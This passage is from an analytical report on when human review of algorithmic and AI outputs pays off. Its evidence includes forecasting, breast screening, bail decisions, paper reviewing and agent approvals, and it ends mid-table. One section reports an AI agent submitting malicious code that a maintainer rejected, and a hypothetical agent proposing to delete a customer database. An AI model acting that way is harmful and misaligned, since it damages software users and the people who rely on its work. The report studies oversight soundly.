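In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin studied more than 60,000 such forecasts at four British-based companies. On average, the companies' planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts. At the three companies that were not retailers, the adjustments lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward adjustments helped more than upward ones, over a third of which went in the wrong direction. If those three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the adjustments would have lowered the error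 by more than 20 points.

The advantage of large adjustments is partly arithmetic, because no adjustment can change the error by more than its own size. In Fildes and Goodwin's example, a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650, and sales turn out to be 580. The error grows from 20 to 70, by the full size of the adjustment. The largest gains and the largest losses must therefore both come from large adjustments. In the data, the gains outweighed the losses. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that changing a forecast a lot takes nerve, so planners do it only when they have good information, such as news of a coming promotion.

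Later evidence gives that explanation little support. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones typically improved it, especially when they were large. But there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them further.

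If the planners had been catching "broken leg" cases, we would expect clearer signs that they knew something the software didn't. A planner who mainly lowers forecasts that are too high could be useful for years, but a formula could learn to make the same correction.

The software's quality also affects how useful the planners look. Fildes and Goodwin found that some companies gave their forecasting methods only three years of sales data, and sometimes only six months, because planners believed that older trends no longer applied. A planner's corrections to a model with too little data are weak evidence of what the same planner would add to a good one.

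The measure may favour downward adjustments. If a shop forecasts sales of 30 units and sells 10, the error is 200%. If it forecasts 10 and sells 30, the error is 67%, although both forecasts missed by 20 units. An average of percentage errors therefore penalises forecasts that are too high more than ones that are too low. This could explain some of the 20-point improvement, but it can't explain why so many upward adjustments went in the wrong direction.

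Accuracy can be a misleading measure of an intervention's value, as it was for the retailer in the 2007 study. Its planners' upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often trying to estimate a level of demand that sales would rarely exceed, so that shelves would not run empty. If the software predicted 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to cover all but the busiest weeks. The planners had never worked out how much stock was worth holding, so their adjustments may still have been wrong, but that can't be determined from the percentage error.

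In these records, the useful adjustments are mostly the large ones. This is a mild form of concentration, because the 2007 study's main comparison counts the top quarter of adjustments as large. Neither study establishes whether a handful of adjustments produced most of the financial value. To find out, a company would have to multiply each change in error by the cost of a missed sale or an unsold item.

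### Merchants' overrides and profit

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment that measured profit directly at a chain of spare-parts shops. It compared an inventory algorithm running without human intervention with the same algorithm when merchants could change its forecast inputs. The merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average. The experiment also supports an older suspicion that forecast accuracy and profit don't always improve together.

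An override can make a forecast less accurate and still save money. In an invented example, an algorithm predicts demand for 10 units of a part, a merchant raises the forecast to 14, and customers want 11. The merchant's forecast is off by three units and the algorithm's by one. But ordering 10 units would lose a sale worth $50, while ordering 14 leaves three spare parts that cost $2 each to keep, so the override leaves the shop $44 better off.

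In an earlier field experiment by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, by contrast, merchants could override an automated tool's decisions about what to stock, and their overrides lowered profit on average. The overrides did better for products in a growth phase, which have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from, than for established ones.

The two results can both be right. In the newer experiment, merchants changed a forecast and the algorithm turned it into an order, so the algorithm could still balance the cost of extra stock against the cost of running out. Overriding the final decision bypasses that balancing. The mix of products could matter as much. For example, if overrides raise profit by 10% on new products and lower it by 8% on established ones, the average effect is positive only when new products bring in more than about 44% of the profit.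 Two shops with equally skilled merchants could therefore get opposite results. The newer experiment also examines how the effect varies with a product's margin, its stage of life and the size of its supplier. Because a shop knows all three before a merchant intervenes, it can reasonably use them to decide where to allow overrides.

Both experiments are good evidence about average profit, which is what a shop owner needs. They don't show whether a few overrides produced most of the gain or the loss. An average of 4.92% could come from thousands of slightly better orders, or from a few parts that would otherwise have run out when they were most needed. Thousands of small improvements would probably happen again next year, but a few avoided shortages might not, and the shop would need a much longer experiment to know.

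### Weather forecasters on ordinary and extreme days

Weather records come closest to showing that people add value in a rare category of cases. The main evidence is the Australian study described earlier, in which meteorologists' edits improved forecasts of extreme heat but showed no benefit on average.

The evidence still comes from one summer, and heatwaves cover large areas. A heatwave that covers 200 weather stations for five days supplies 1,000 station-days of extreme heat but only one weather pattern for the forecasters to get right. The value clearly came in hot conditions, but finding out whether it came from many hot spells or from two or three would require a concentration curve by heatwave instead of by station.

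The baseline has also changed, because the meteorologists were editing an older automated forecast and AI weather models have since become serious competitors. The comparison by Biegert and colleagues described earlier gives an idea of how much room the new models leave for a human editor. For every 100 heat records that occurred, its error rates for Aurora, an AI model, and the physics-based European model work out as follows:

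| | Aurora | Physics-based model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Records correctly predicted | 27 | 53 |
| Records missed | 73 | 47 |
| False alarms | 11 | 98 |

A forecaster who reviewed Aurora's output would have many missed records to catch, but a weather service could catch 26 more by switching to the physics-based model. The switch would also produce 87 more false alarms, or more than three for each extra record caught. In the cost–loss model, if protection works completely, the switch is worthwhile for anyone whose protection costs less than about 23% of the loss. To be worth paying for, a human editor has to catch missed records with fewer false alarms per record than the switch produces, and also beat an Aurora forecast recalibrated to predict records more often.

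The Australian study doesn't test whether meteorologists can do this, because it predates these models' use in forecasting. The comparison of models doesn't either, because it includes no human forecasters. Weather services already have nearly everything they need to run a fair test. They would save the AI model's recalibrated forecast before a meteorologist edits it, then score both versions on every day of several summers.

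## What do records of expert review show about rare catches?

Unlike weather services and shops, which learn how every forecast turned out, experts who check individual cases often don't learn the outcome, so good records of what they add are scarce. Breast screening has some of the best records, because a cancer that everyone missed is often found within a few years, through symptoms or at the next screening.

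### The second reader in breast screening

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Most of the women screened are healthy, so the second reader seldom changes the result. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counted what second readers added in 99,013 Dutch examinations. Neither radiologist knew the other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman for more tests if either radiologist asked.

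| | First reader alone | Both readers | Added by the second reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| Recalls of women without cancer | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |

The second reader changed the result for 0.6% of women and raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000. Each extra cancer found counts as a catch, and each unnecessary recall counts as a harmful override. If all errors count equally, the second reader made the programme worse, with 448 more errors and accuracy 0.45 percentage points lower. But ignoring the cost of the second reading, the second reader is worth having if missing a cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. About two-thirds of the extra recalls led only to more imaging, and the rest included a biopsy.

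The harm avoided by each catch is harder to establish, because without the second reader most of these women would have been diagnosed later and some never. Of the 82 cancers, 21 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and 36 were invasive tumours of the lowest grade. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that some small tumours of this kind would never have harmed the patient. Nine of the 82 were invasive tumours of the highest grade. If early detection mattered only for those nine, the second reader's value would come from one examination in 11,000. Coolen and colleagues also can't be sure that the first readers would have read the same way without a second reader.

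Another study provides stronger evidence for double reading than it reports. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* counted 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading among 28,636 women, and reported no significant difference between the reading strategies it compared (p = 0.768). That p-value is for separate groups of women, but both totals come from the same women. If double reading found every cancer that single reading found, plus 11 more, McNemar's test gives a z of 3.3, which is strong evidence of a real gain.

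A few reviewers can also account for most of the catches. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in changing pairs, and second readers found 37 cancers that the first readers had missed. Two specialists in breast imaging found 25 of them. The average value of a second reader in that programme is therefore a poor guide to what any one of the eight contributed.

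### When AI does part of the reading

A second radiologist may add much less once an AI system has examined the image. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a process in which AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI process cut the number of readings by 44%. At most about 15% of the women in the AI group can have had a second human reading. Radiologists still found 338 cancers in that group, compared with 262 in the double-reading group, and recalled only seven more women who didn't have cancer.

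The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the misses that matter most, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the standard double reading group (about 93). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates was 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group might have had up to 18% more interval cancers, just inside the 20% margin the researchers set in advance.

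This is good evidence that a screening programme that uses AI can drop most second human readings. It doesn't measure what the remaining radiologist adds, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to justify replacing the radiologist altogether.

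*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to counting what people add to AI. The study, called PRAIM, followed 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software made by Vara, a company that employs some of the study's authors. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist judged an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without.

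Those rates measure what AI added to human reading. The reverse, what radiologists added to AI, can be measured from the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers that would have gone undiagnosed at that screening if the normal tag had been final. They made one catch in about 7,700 examinations, with 94 unnecessary recalls for each. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the gain in cancers found would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have fallen to 15% below those of the group without AI.

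The 20 catches may understate what a radiologist can add. In the group read without the software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have called normal, nearly twice the rate in the group read with it. A normal tag may make radiologists look less carefully, and the prevalence effect would also make them miss more cancers. But the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The radiologists also chose which examinations to read with the software, and they recalled slightly more women with the tag than without it, which inattention alone would not explain.

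In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. Some of the rejections spared healthy women a recall, and others may turn out to be very harmful. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed will also appear only after longer follow-up.

A British study did have that follow-up, and it found many overrides of both kinds. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used old mammograms from 45,602 women whose health was known for the next 39 months. Google, which employs some of the researchers, supplied an AI system to replace the second reader. When a case needed arbitration, a pair of human readers made the final decision.

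Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI system had flagged 65.4% of the women who had cancer or developed it during the follow-up, and had cleared 88.2% of the others. Arbitration lowered the first figure to 49.2% and raised the second to 96.8%. The arbitrators prevented about 3,860 unnecessary recalls and dismissed about 117 cancers, 93 of which the AI system had flagged. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points, but the arbitrators did more harm than good if each dismissed cancer did more than 33 times as much harm as an unnecessary recall.

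That calculation assumes that a recall would have found the cancer, which is doubtful for many of the 93. Eighty were found only between screenings or at the next round, so they may have been invisible or tiny when the arbitrators saw the images. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI system had marked the wrong place. Recalling those women would have been right only by luck, and further tests might well have found nothing. The harm done by the arbitrators' mistakes therefore depends on what a hospital would have found if it had recalled a few dozen women.

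Case-by-case counts also leave out the work of people who supervise the system as a whole. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's system at 12 live sites and found that the new data differed enough from the old to require a new threshold for flagging a case. One person who notices such a change and adjusts the threshold can correct thousands of outputs without overriding any of them individually.

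### Judges who override a risk score

Screening programmes eventually learn the outcomes of most women they send home, but a bail judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. This is the selective labels problem again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the value of judges' overrides in a large American city despite this problem. An algorithm there scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial. It then recommended release or detention, but the judges often decided otherwise.

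The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Comparing misconduct alone would have made a strict judge look skilful just for releasing fewer people. At the same release rate, a judge can do better than the algorithm only by making better choices about whom to release.

To find the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers had to estimate the rate if everyone below a given risk score were released. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly all of these defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge releases 80% of the defendants below the cutoff and 14% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 15% commit misconduct. Extending the line to 100% gives 16%. If 70% of all defendants fall below the cutoff, 16% is the algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases 70%. If a judge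 also releases 70% of defendants but 18% of those released commit misconduct, the judge's rate is two points worse than the algorithm's. The researchers repeated this for many cutoffs to match the judges' different release rates.

Unlike the instrumental-variable calculation described earlier, this method doesn't require lenient judges to release everyone whom strict judges would. But it depends on the shape chosen for the line beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they tried several shapes and when they calculated bounds instead of extending the line all the way.

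Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. When they overrode it, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges were hard to identify because they had similar experience, politics and demographics to the others, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar kinds of defendants. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in using information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also relied too much on facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

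After hearing a case in which a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants whose observable risk was low. Misconduct at a given release rate did not detectably change, so the experience had made them intervene more without making them better at choosing whom to detain. An organisation that trains reviewers by retelling its worst failures could produce the same result.

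These findings seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial described earlier, in which the judge's decisions led to less unnecessary cash bail than the algorithm's recommendations would have. Both can be right, because the studies measure different things. The Wisconsin judge mostly overrode the algorithm to be more lenient, and avoiding unnecessary bail counted in the judge's favor, so that trial largely measured whether the algorithm was too strict. Angelova and colleagues measure whether people can tell which defendants are dangerous. They hold the release rate fixed, so a judge who is merely more lenient than the algorithm scores no better.

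Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This is strong evidence against the idea that the weaker judges still add value by stopping a few very violent people. It doesn't quite rule the idea out, because a broad category such as violent crime contains many assaults for every murder, and a judge who was unusually good at preventing murders might not stand out.

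### Whether people notice that a score is wrong

The judges' record shows how overrides turned out, but not whether people respond when an algorithm malfunctions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines such a malfunction at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate, and a tool showed them a risk score for each report. A technical fault had given the tool some wrong inputs, so the researchers could compare the score that staff saw with the one they should have seen.

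Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is evidence that people can catch errors nobody has told them about. In the nursing study described earlier, by contrast, participants followed misleading predictions into serious misjudgements. One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had sources of their own, including the caller's account, while the nurses saw much the same patient data that the algorithm used. The result doesn't show how much the departures were worth, because staff may still have followed wrong scores most of the time, and a wrong score doesn't always lead to harm.

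College advisers also seem to use information that an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a programme at Georgia State University in which software identified students at risk and advisers decided how to help. It tests whether an adviser's choice of action is still related to a student's later results after accounting for everything the algorithm could know. If not, there is no sign that the adviser used extra information. Five of 20 kinds of action showed such a relationship at the 5% level, when one or two might do so by chance, and those five made up about two-thirds of the actions taken. The advisers' notes mention family circumstances and financial trouble that no administrative database would contain.

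Passing the test doesn't prove that the advice worked. An adviser who sends struggling students to counselling will pass even if counselling does nothing, because those students later get worse marks. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can never establish this kind of expertise. In a randomised trial, the whole programme raised the institution's graduation rate by seven percentage points after six years, but that is the combined effect of the software, the advisers and more frequent meetings. The institution was the only one of 11 in the trial with a significant benefit.

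### Human and AI reviewers of the same papers

Comparing AI and human reviews of the same text shows which problems only people raised. Wu (2026) made this comparison in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, using 20 computer-architecture papers from Wu's own submission history. Ten AI reviewers, all running on Claude Opus 4.7 with different instructions, commented on each paper. Wu then checked how many of the concerns in the original human reviews the AI reviewers had also raised.

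| Severity of the human concern | Share the AI also raised | Concerns the AI missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major | 96% | 6 |
| Moderate | 86% | 64 |
| Minor | 41% | 41 |

The AI reviewers missed 111 concerns that human reviewers raised, and only six of those were major. On this evidence, the human reviewers mostly added smaller points, which contradicts the claim that human review is valuable mainly in the few cases that matter most.

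The six major concerns that the AI missed are less negligible when counted by paper. They came from three of the 20 papers, so an author who relied on the AI review alone had a 15% chance of missing something major, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 38%. For one paper, the AI reviewers missed half of the major concerns. The importance of these misses also depends on the weights used. Wu weights major, moderate and minor concerns 3, 2 and 1, which makes the six about 10% of the weighted total of concerns the AI missed. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, they would be 47%.

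Several features of the study probably make the AI look more thorough than it was. The same AI model that wrote the reviews also decided whether two comments matched, and it counted a comment on a related angle as a match. AI also assigned the severity labels to the human comments. On the other hand, Wu treats every human concern as correct, so a reviewer's mistaken objection counts as something the AI should have found. The AI reviewers raised another 29 points per paper that no human had mentioned, and nobody checked which were right.

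Human reviewers will probably add less as AI reviewing improves. When Wu raised the number of AI reviewers from four to ten, the share of human concerns that the AI reviewers found rose from 72% to 85% and was still rising. In 83% of the misses, none of the chosen AI reviewers covered the relevant angle. A journal that wanted to measure what its human reviewers add would have to compare them with the best AI panel it could run, then have an expert judge whether the major concerns the panel missed were real.

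### Approvals, interruptions and one refusal

People who use AI agents often face a simpler decision, which is whether to let the next action go ahead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

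As with any reviewer, the user's value depends on how many requests were harmful, which of those the user refused, and how much damage those would have done. Neither kind of figure measures this. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests from an agent and approve 950. One refuses 50 harmless commands and approves the command that deletes the customer database. The other refuses that command and 49 harmless ones. Both have the same approval rate, but only the second person prevented the deletion. A third person might approve all 1,000 and be right every time, because the agent never proposed anything dangerous.

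In runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an open-source maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a publicly available program, rejected malicious code from an AI agent. This single refusal shows that such a catch is possible, but its value depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody knows. Another maintainer or an automatic scan might have found the code the next day, or thousands of people might have installed it.

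The refusal also gives almost no information about how often maintainers would catch such code. If this were the only attempt, one catch in one attempt would be consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. A useful estimate would also need a count of the malicious contributions that maintainers accepted, which are much harder to find because they look like ordinary code.

### Whether average results can settle the matter

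Sceptics of human oversight can now point to a lot of evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. He adds that the policies make matters worse by creating a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, assign a person to oversee it and blame that person when it fails.

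The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together tended to improve on that benchmark when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The same researchers' later analysis of generative AI, described at the start, found a somewhat larger shortfall.

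These averages are strong evidence against assuming that a person will improve a good AI system's ordinary output, but they provide very little evidence about rare, severe errors. The reviewer in the worked example is worth ten times the cost of review, almost entirely because of two catches. In the standard deviation units of a meta-analysis, the reviewer's effect on losses is only about +0.02, because the two errors caught also make the standard deviation very large. In the version where the reviewer makes two disastrous overrides, the effect is about −0.02. A meta-analyst would consider both effects practically zero, although one reviewer saves half a million dollars and the other loses nearly as much.

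The experiments would also have to include the rare errors. If each of the 106 experiments had used 50 different cases, an error that occurs once in 5,000 cases would have appeared about once across all of them. Laboratory tasks also often give the person and the AI the same information, which removes the main advantage that the better judges and the college advisers seem to have had.

An average can still be enough to settle a claim about rare cases if it measures the relevant outcome and includes enough of those cases. MASAI measured interval cancers directly, in a trial large enough to put an upper bound on any increase in them. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis for violent crime alone. Both averages are far more informative about serious errors than overall accuracy would be.

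Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. That is reasonable, given how often the average results of oversight have been disappointing. An agency that claims a rare benefit would need to test its reviewers on the rare errors they are supposed to catch.

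## When is a rare catch worth the cost of review?

Reviewing an output pays when the loss it should avoid is larger than the cost of the review plus the harm that reviewers sometimes do:

p × d × L > c + h

Here p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, L is the error's severity, c is the cost of the review, and h is the expected loss from harmful overrides. The cost–loss model makes a similar comparison, but in its simplest form the protection always works and never does damage.

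Suppose a review costs $5, the reviewer corrects 60% of serious errors, each uncorrected serious error costs $250,000, and there are no harmful overrides. Review then pays if p, the rate of serious errors, is greater than 5 / (0.6 × 250,000), or 1 in 30,000. At that rate, the reviewer catches one serious error per 50,000 outputs. The earlier break-even rate of one catch in 62,000 was lower because it also included a benefit of about $1 per output from correcting ordinary errors.

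By the rule of three, an audit must find no serious errors in about 90,000 outputs to show that the error rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 30,000. If the auditor recognises only 80% of serious errors, the audit needs about 112,500 outputs. Showing that the rate is above break-even can take far fewer outputs, because three serious errors in 10,000 would be enough.

If harmful overrides cost another $5 per output, the break-even rate doubles to 1 in 15,000.

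### Uncertain and ruinous losses

Often nobody knows the severity to within a factor of ten. The next table uses the same $5 cost and 60% detection rate and leaves out harmful overrides.

| Severity | Break-even error rate | Error-free outputs needed to show the rate is lower |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $25,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| $250,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |
| $2.5 million | 1 in 300,000 | 900,000 |

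A decision-maker who considers all three severities equally likely should use their average, $925,000, which gives a break-even rate of 1 in 111,000. Using the middle value would understate the case for review, because the highest value raises the average far more than the lowest one reduces it. The same applies to harmful overrides of uncertain severity, so this uncertainty doesn't always favour review.

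The rule also treats a $250,000 loss as exactly 50,000 times as bad as a $5 review, which is wrong for a company that the loss would nearly bankrupt. Economists often represent this aversion with *logarithmic utility*, under which every halving of a company's capital is equally bad. For a company with $300,000, losing $250,000 is then as bad as

300,000 × ln(300,000 / 50,000) ≈ $540,000

would be if small losses were all that mattered. The break-even rate falls to about 1 in 64,500. For a company with $10 million, it hardly changes. If a harmful override could also ruin the company, its cost needs the same adjustment.

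Limited liability can make review worth less to a company's owners than to everyone affected. If an error does $2.5 million of damage to customers and the company has only $300,000, the owners can't lose more than $300,000. Review is then worth its cost to the owners only if the rate of serious errors exceeds 1 in 36,000, but it is worth its cost to everyone affected at any rate above 1 in 300,000. Between those rates, the owners would save money by dropping review, but customers would on average lose more than the owners saved.

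### Valuing an operator nobody has needed

Nuclear engineers have long had to value safeguards that may never operate. In *probabilistic risk assessment*, they draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, and calculate the accident's probability from the probability of each failure. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures of how much each safeguard matters:

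risk achievement worth (RAW) = total risk if the safeguard always fails / present risk

risk reduction worth (RRW) = present risk / total risk if the safeguard never fails

Vesely and Davis (1985) developed measures of risk importance for human actions as well as equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses risk importance to decide how closely to examine changes to plant operators' actions.

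For example, suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical reactor. The reactor explodes if either of these happens:

- A pipe bursts, which happens twice in a million years.
- The AI system loses control (once in 100 years), the automatic shutdown fails (1 time in 1,000) and the operator fails to open a relief valve (1 time in 10).

The AI system and the shutdown fail together once in 100,000 years, or ten times in a million years. The operator prevents nine of the ten explosions that would result.

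| Operator | Explosions per million years |
|---|---:|
| As now, failing 1 time in 10 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Always fails | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Never fails | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The operator's RAW is 12 / 3 = 4, and the RRW is 3 / 2 = 1.5. Without the operator's action, explosions would be four times as frequent.

Over 30 years, there is a 99.97% chance that nobody needs the operator to open the valve, so an evaluator who looked only at the record would probably find no catches. The evaluator could still calculate the operator's value from the fault tree. Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018), in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications*, note that the 1983 report also defined RAW as a difference instead of a ratio. Here that difference is nine explosions per million years. If an explosion costs $10 billion, the operator's readiness is worth $90,000 a year.

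The difference is more useful than the ratio for deciding whether to pay someone. If an explosion cost only $1 million, the RAW would still be 4, but the operator would save $9 a year.

This value depends on the probabilities in the tree. If the operator actually failed half the time, the value would fall to $50,000 a year. The RAW would be 12 / 7, or about 1.7, which is below 2, a threshold that nuclear guidelines use for safety significance. A plant can estimate the operator's failure rate in a simulator, but a simulated emergency has the same weaknesses as a seeded error.

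The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) calls such thresholds somewhat arbitrary and warns that an incomplete assessment of human performance distorts the results. It adds that items can look unimportant one at a time but matter as a group. In the reactor example, the operator's RAW is 4 and the shutdown's is about 334, but a power cut that disabled both would raise the risk more than 3,000-fold.

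A safeguard's RAW can't exceed one divided by its failure probability. An operator who fails 1 time in 10 can't have a RAW above 10, however important the job is, so the measure tends to rank reliable machines above fallible people. Improving a safeguard can also make an organisation more dependent on it. In an example by Vrbanić and colleagues, a system's only safeguard fails 1 time in 10. Halving its failure rate halves the risk but doubles its RAW from 10 to 20. Adding a poor backup that fails half the time also halves the risk, but the original safeguard's RAW stays at 10.

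Neither measure subtracts the harm an operator might cause. If the operator also caused ten explosions per million years by opening the valve at the wrong time, that would be slightly more than the nine prevented. The analyst has to add such mistakes to the tree as a separate branch and remove that branch when calculating the risk without an operator.

### Reviewing a selection

An organisation can cut the cost of review by using people only where they are likely to add something. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which aspects of a document a person should judge when an AI model has already judged them all. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about one aspect is

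(effect on the final decision)² × variance of the human judgement that the AI can't predict

A human opinion adds no value if the AI model already predicts it or if it wouldn't affect the decision. A constant bias in the model doesn't make human review valuable either. If the model always scores originality two points too high, subtracting two points fixes it.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects and tried to predict the reviewers' average score on a scale of 1 to 10. With only GPT-5 mini's judgements, the average error was about 0.70 points. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced it to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from using all ten human judgements without the AI's. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance.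 Asking about randomly chosen aspects instead gave an error 0.08 to 0.17 points higher.

This test used existing reviews, so no reviewer answered fewer questions. The researchers used an AI model to extract judgements from the reviews, then used those judgements to predict the scores in the same reviews. They acknowledge that this probably inflates the results. In a stricter test, they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores. Three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave.

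The rule never selected ethics because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so it contributed very little variance. For example, suppose originality moves the score by one point in half of all papers, and an ethical problem moves it by three points in 2% of them. If the AI model can't predict either, the value is 1² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for originality and 3² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.18 for ethics. Neither number includes the harm that publishing an unethical study might do. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person judge aspects like ethics. Doing so for ethics took one more question per paper and changed the average error by at most 0.0071 points. They also recommend full human review of a random sample.

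Sometimes the number of overrides is limited. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can override a standard recommendation K times in T periods. The best rule is to override when the gain now is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later.

Suppose a caseworker has two days to use one override. Each day, an override has a 50% chance of gaining $100 and otherwise gains nothing. Saving the override is worth $50 on average, so the caseworker should take a $100 gain on the first day. Now suppose one case in 100 offers $10,000, 49 offer $100 and the other 50 offer nothing. Saving the override is now worth $149 on average, so the caseworker should pass up a $100 gain on the first day.

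Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same amount doesn't change how often the caseworker should override. The best override rate depends instead on the shape of the distribution of gains. In a simulation with five overrides and 20 periods, heavy-tailed gains led the caseworker to save most overrides for the end, while thin-tailed gains led to a nearly constant rate. An employer therefore can't tell from a low override rate alone whether a reviewer is wisely patient or inattentive.

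The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each override would gain and that no override does harm, so it leaves out two of the main difficulties in human oversight. The accompanying data, from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, can't fill that gap because they don't show what any override gained. The caseworkers also had no algorithm to override, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to their placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers were less likely to deny households transitional housing when places had recently opened, and the odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues say that staffing and intake schedules could explain the weekly pattern.

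### When costly errors look routine

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that the best policy in its setting automates cases where the AI system is confident and sends uncertain ones to people. People also put in less effort when the AI system is confident, so dropping those reviews misses fewer errors than it would if reviewers gave them full effort. If reviewers catch only 20% of the serious errors in confident outputs, reviewing those outputs is worthwhile only when more than 1 in 10,000 of them contain a serious error.

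Reviewing only the outputs that look riskiest could miss the most expensive errors, because those may be among the high-confidence outputs. A forged invoice, for instance, is made to look like an ordinary one. The next table compares reviewing all of 10,000 outputs with reviewing the 2,000 that look riskiest. It assumes that the 10,000 outputs contain one $250,000 error on average, that each review costs $5, that reviewers have a 60% chance of catching an error in an output they review, and that they make no harmful overrides.

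| Outputs reviewed | Chance the serious error is among them | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Net value |
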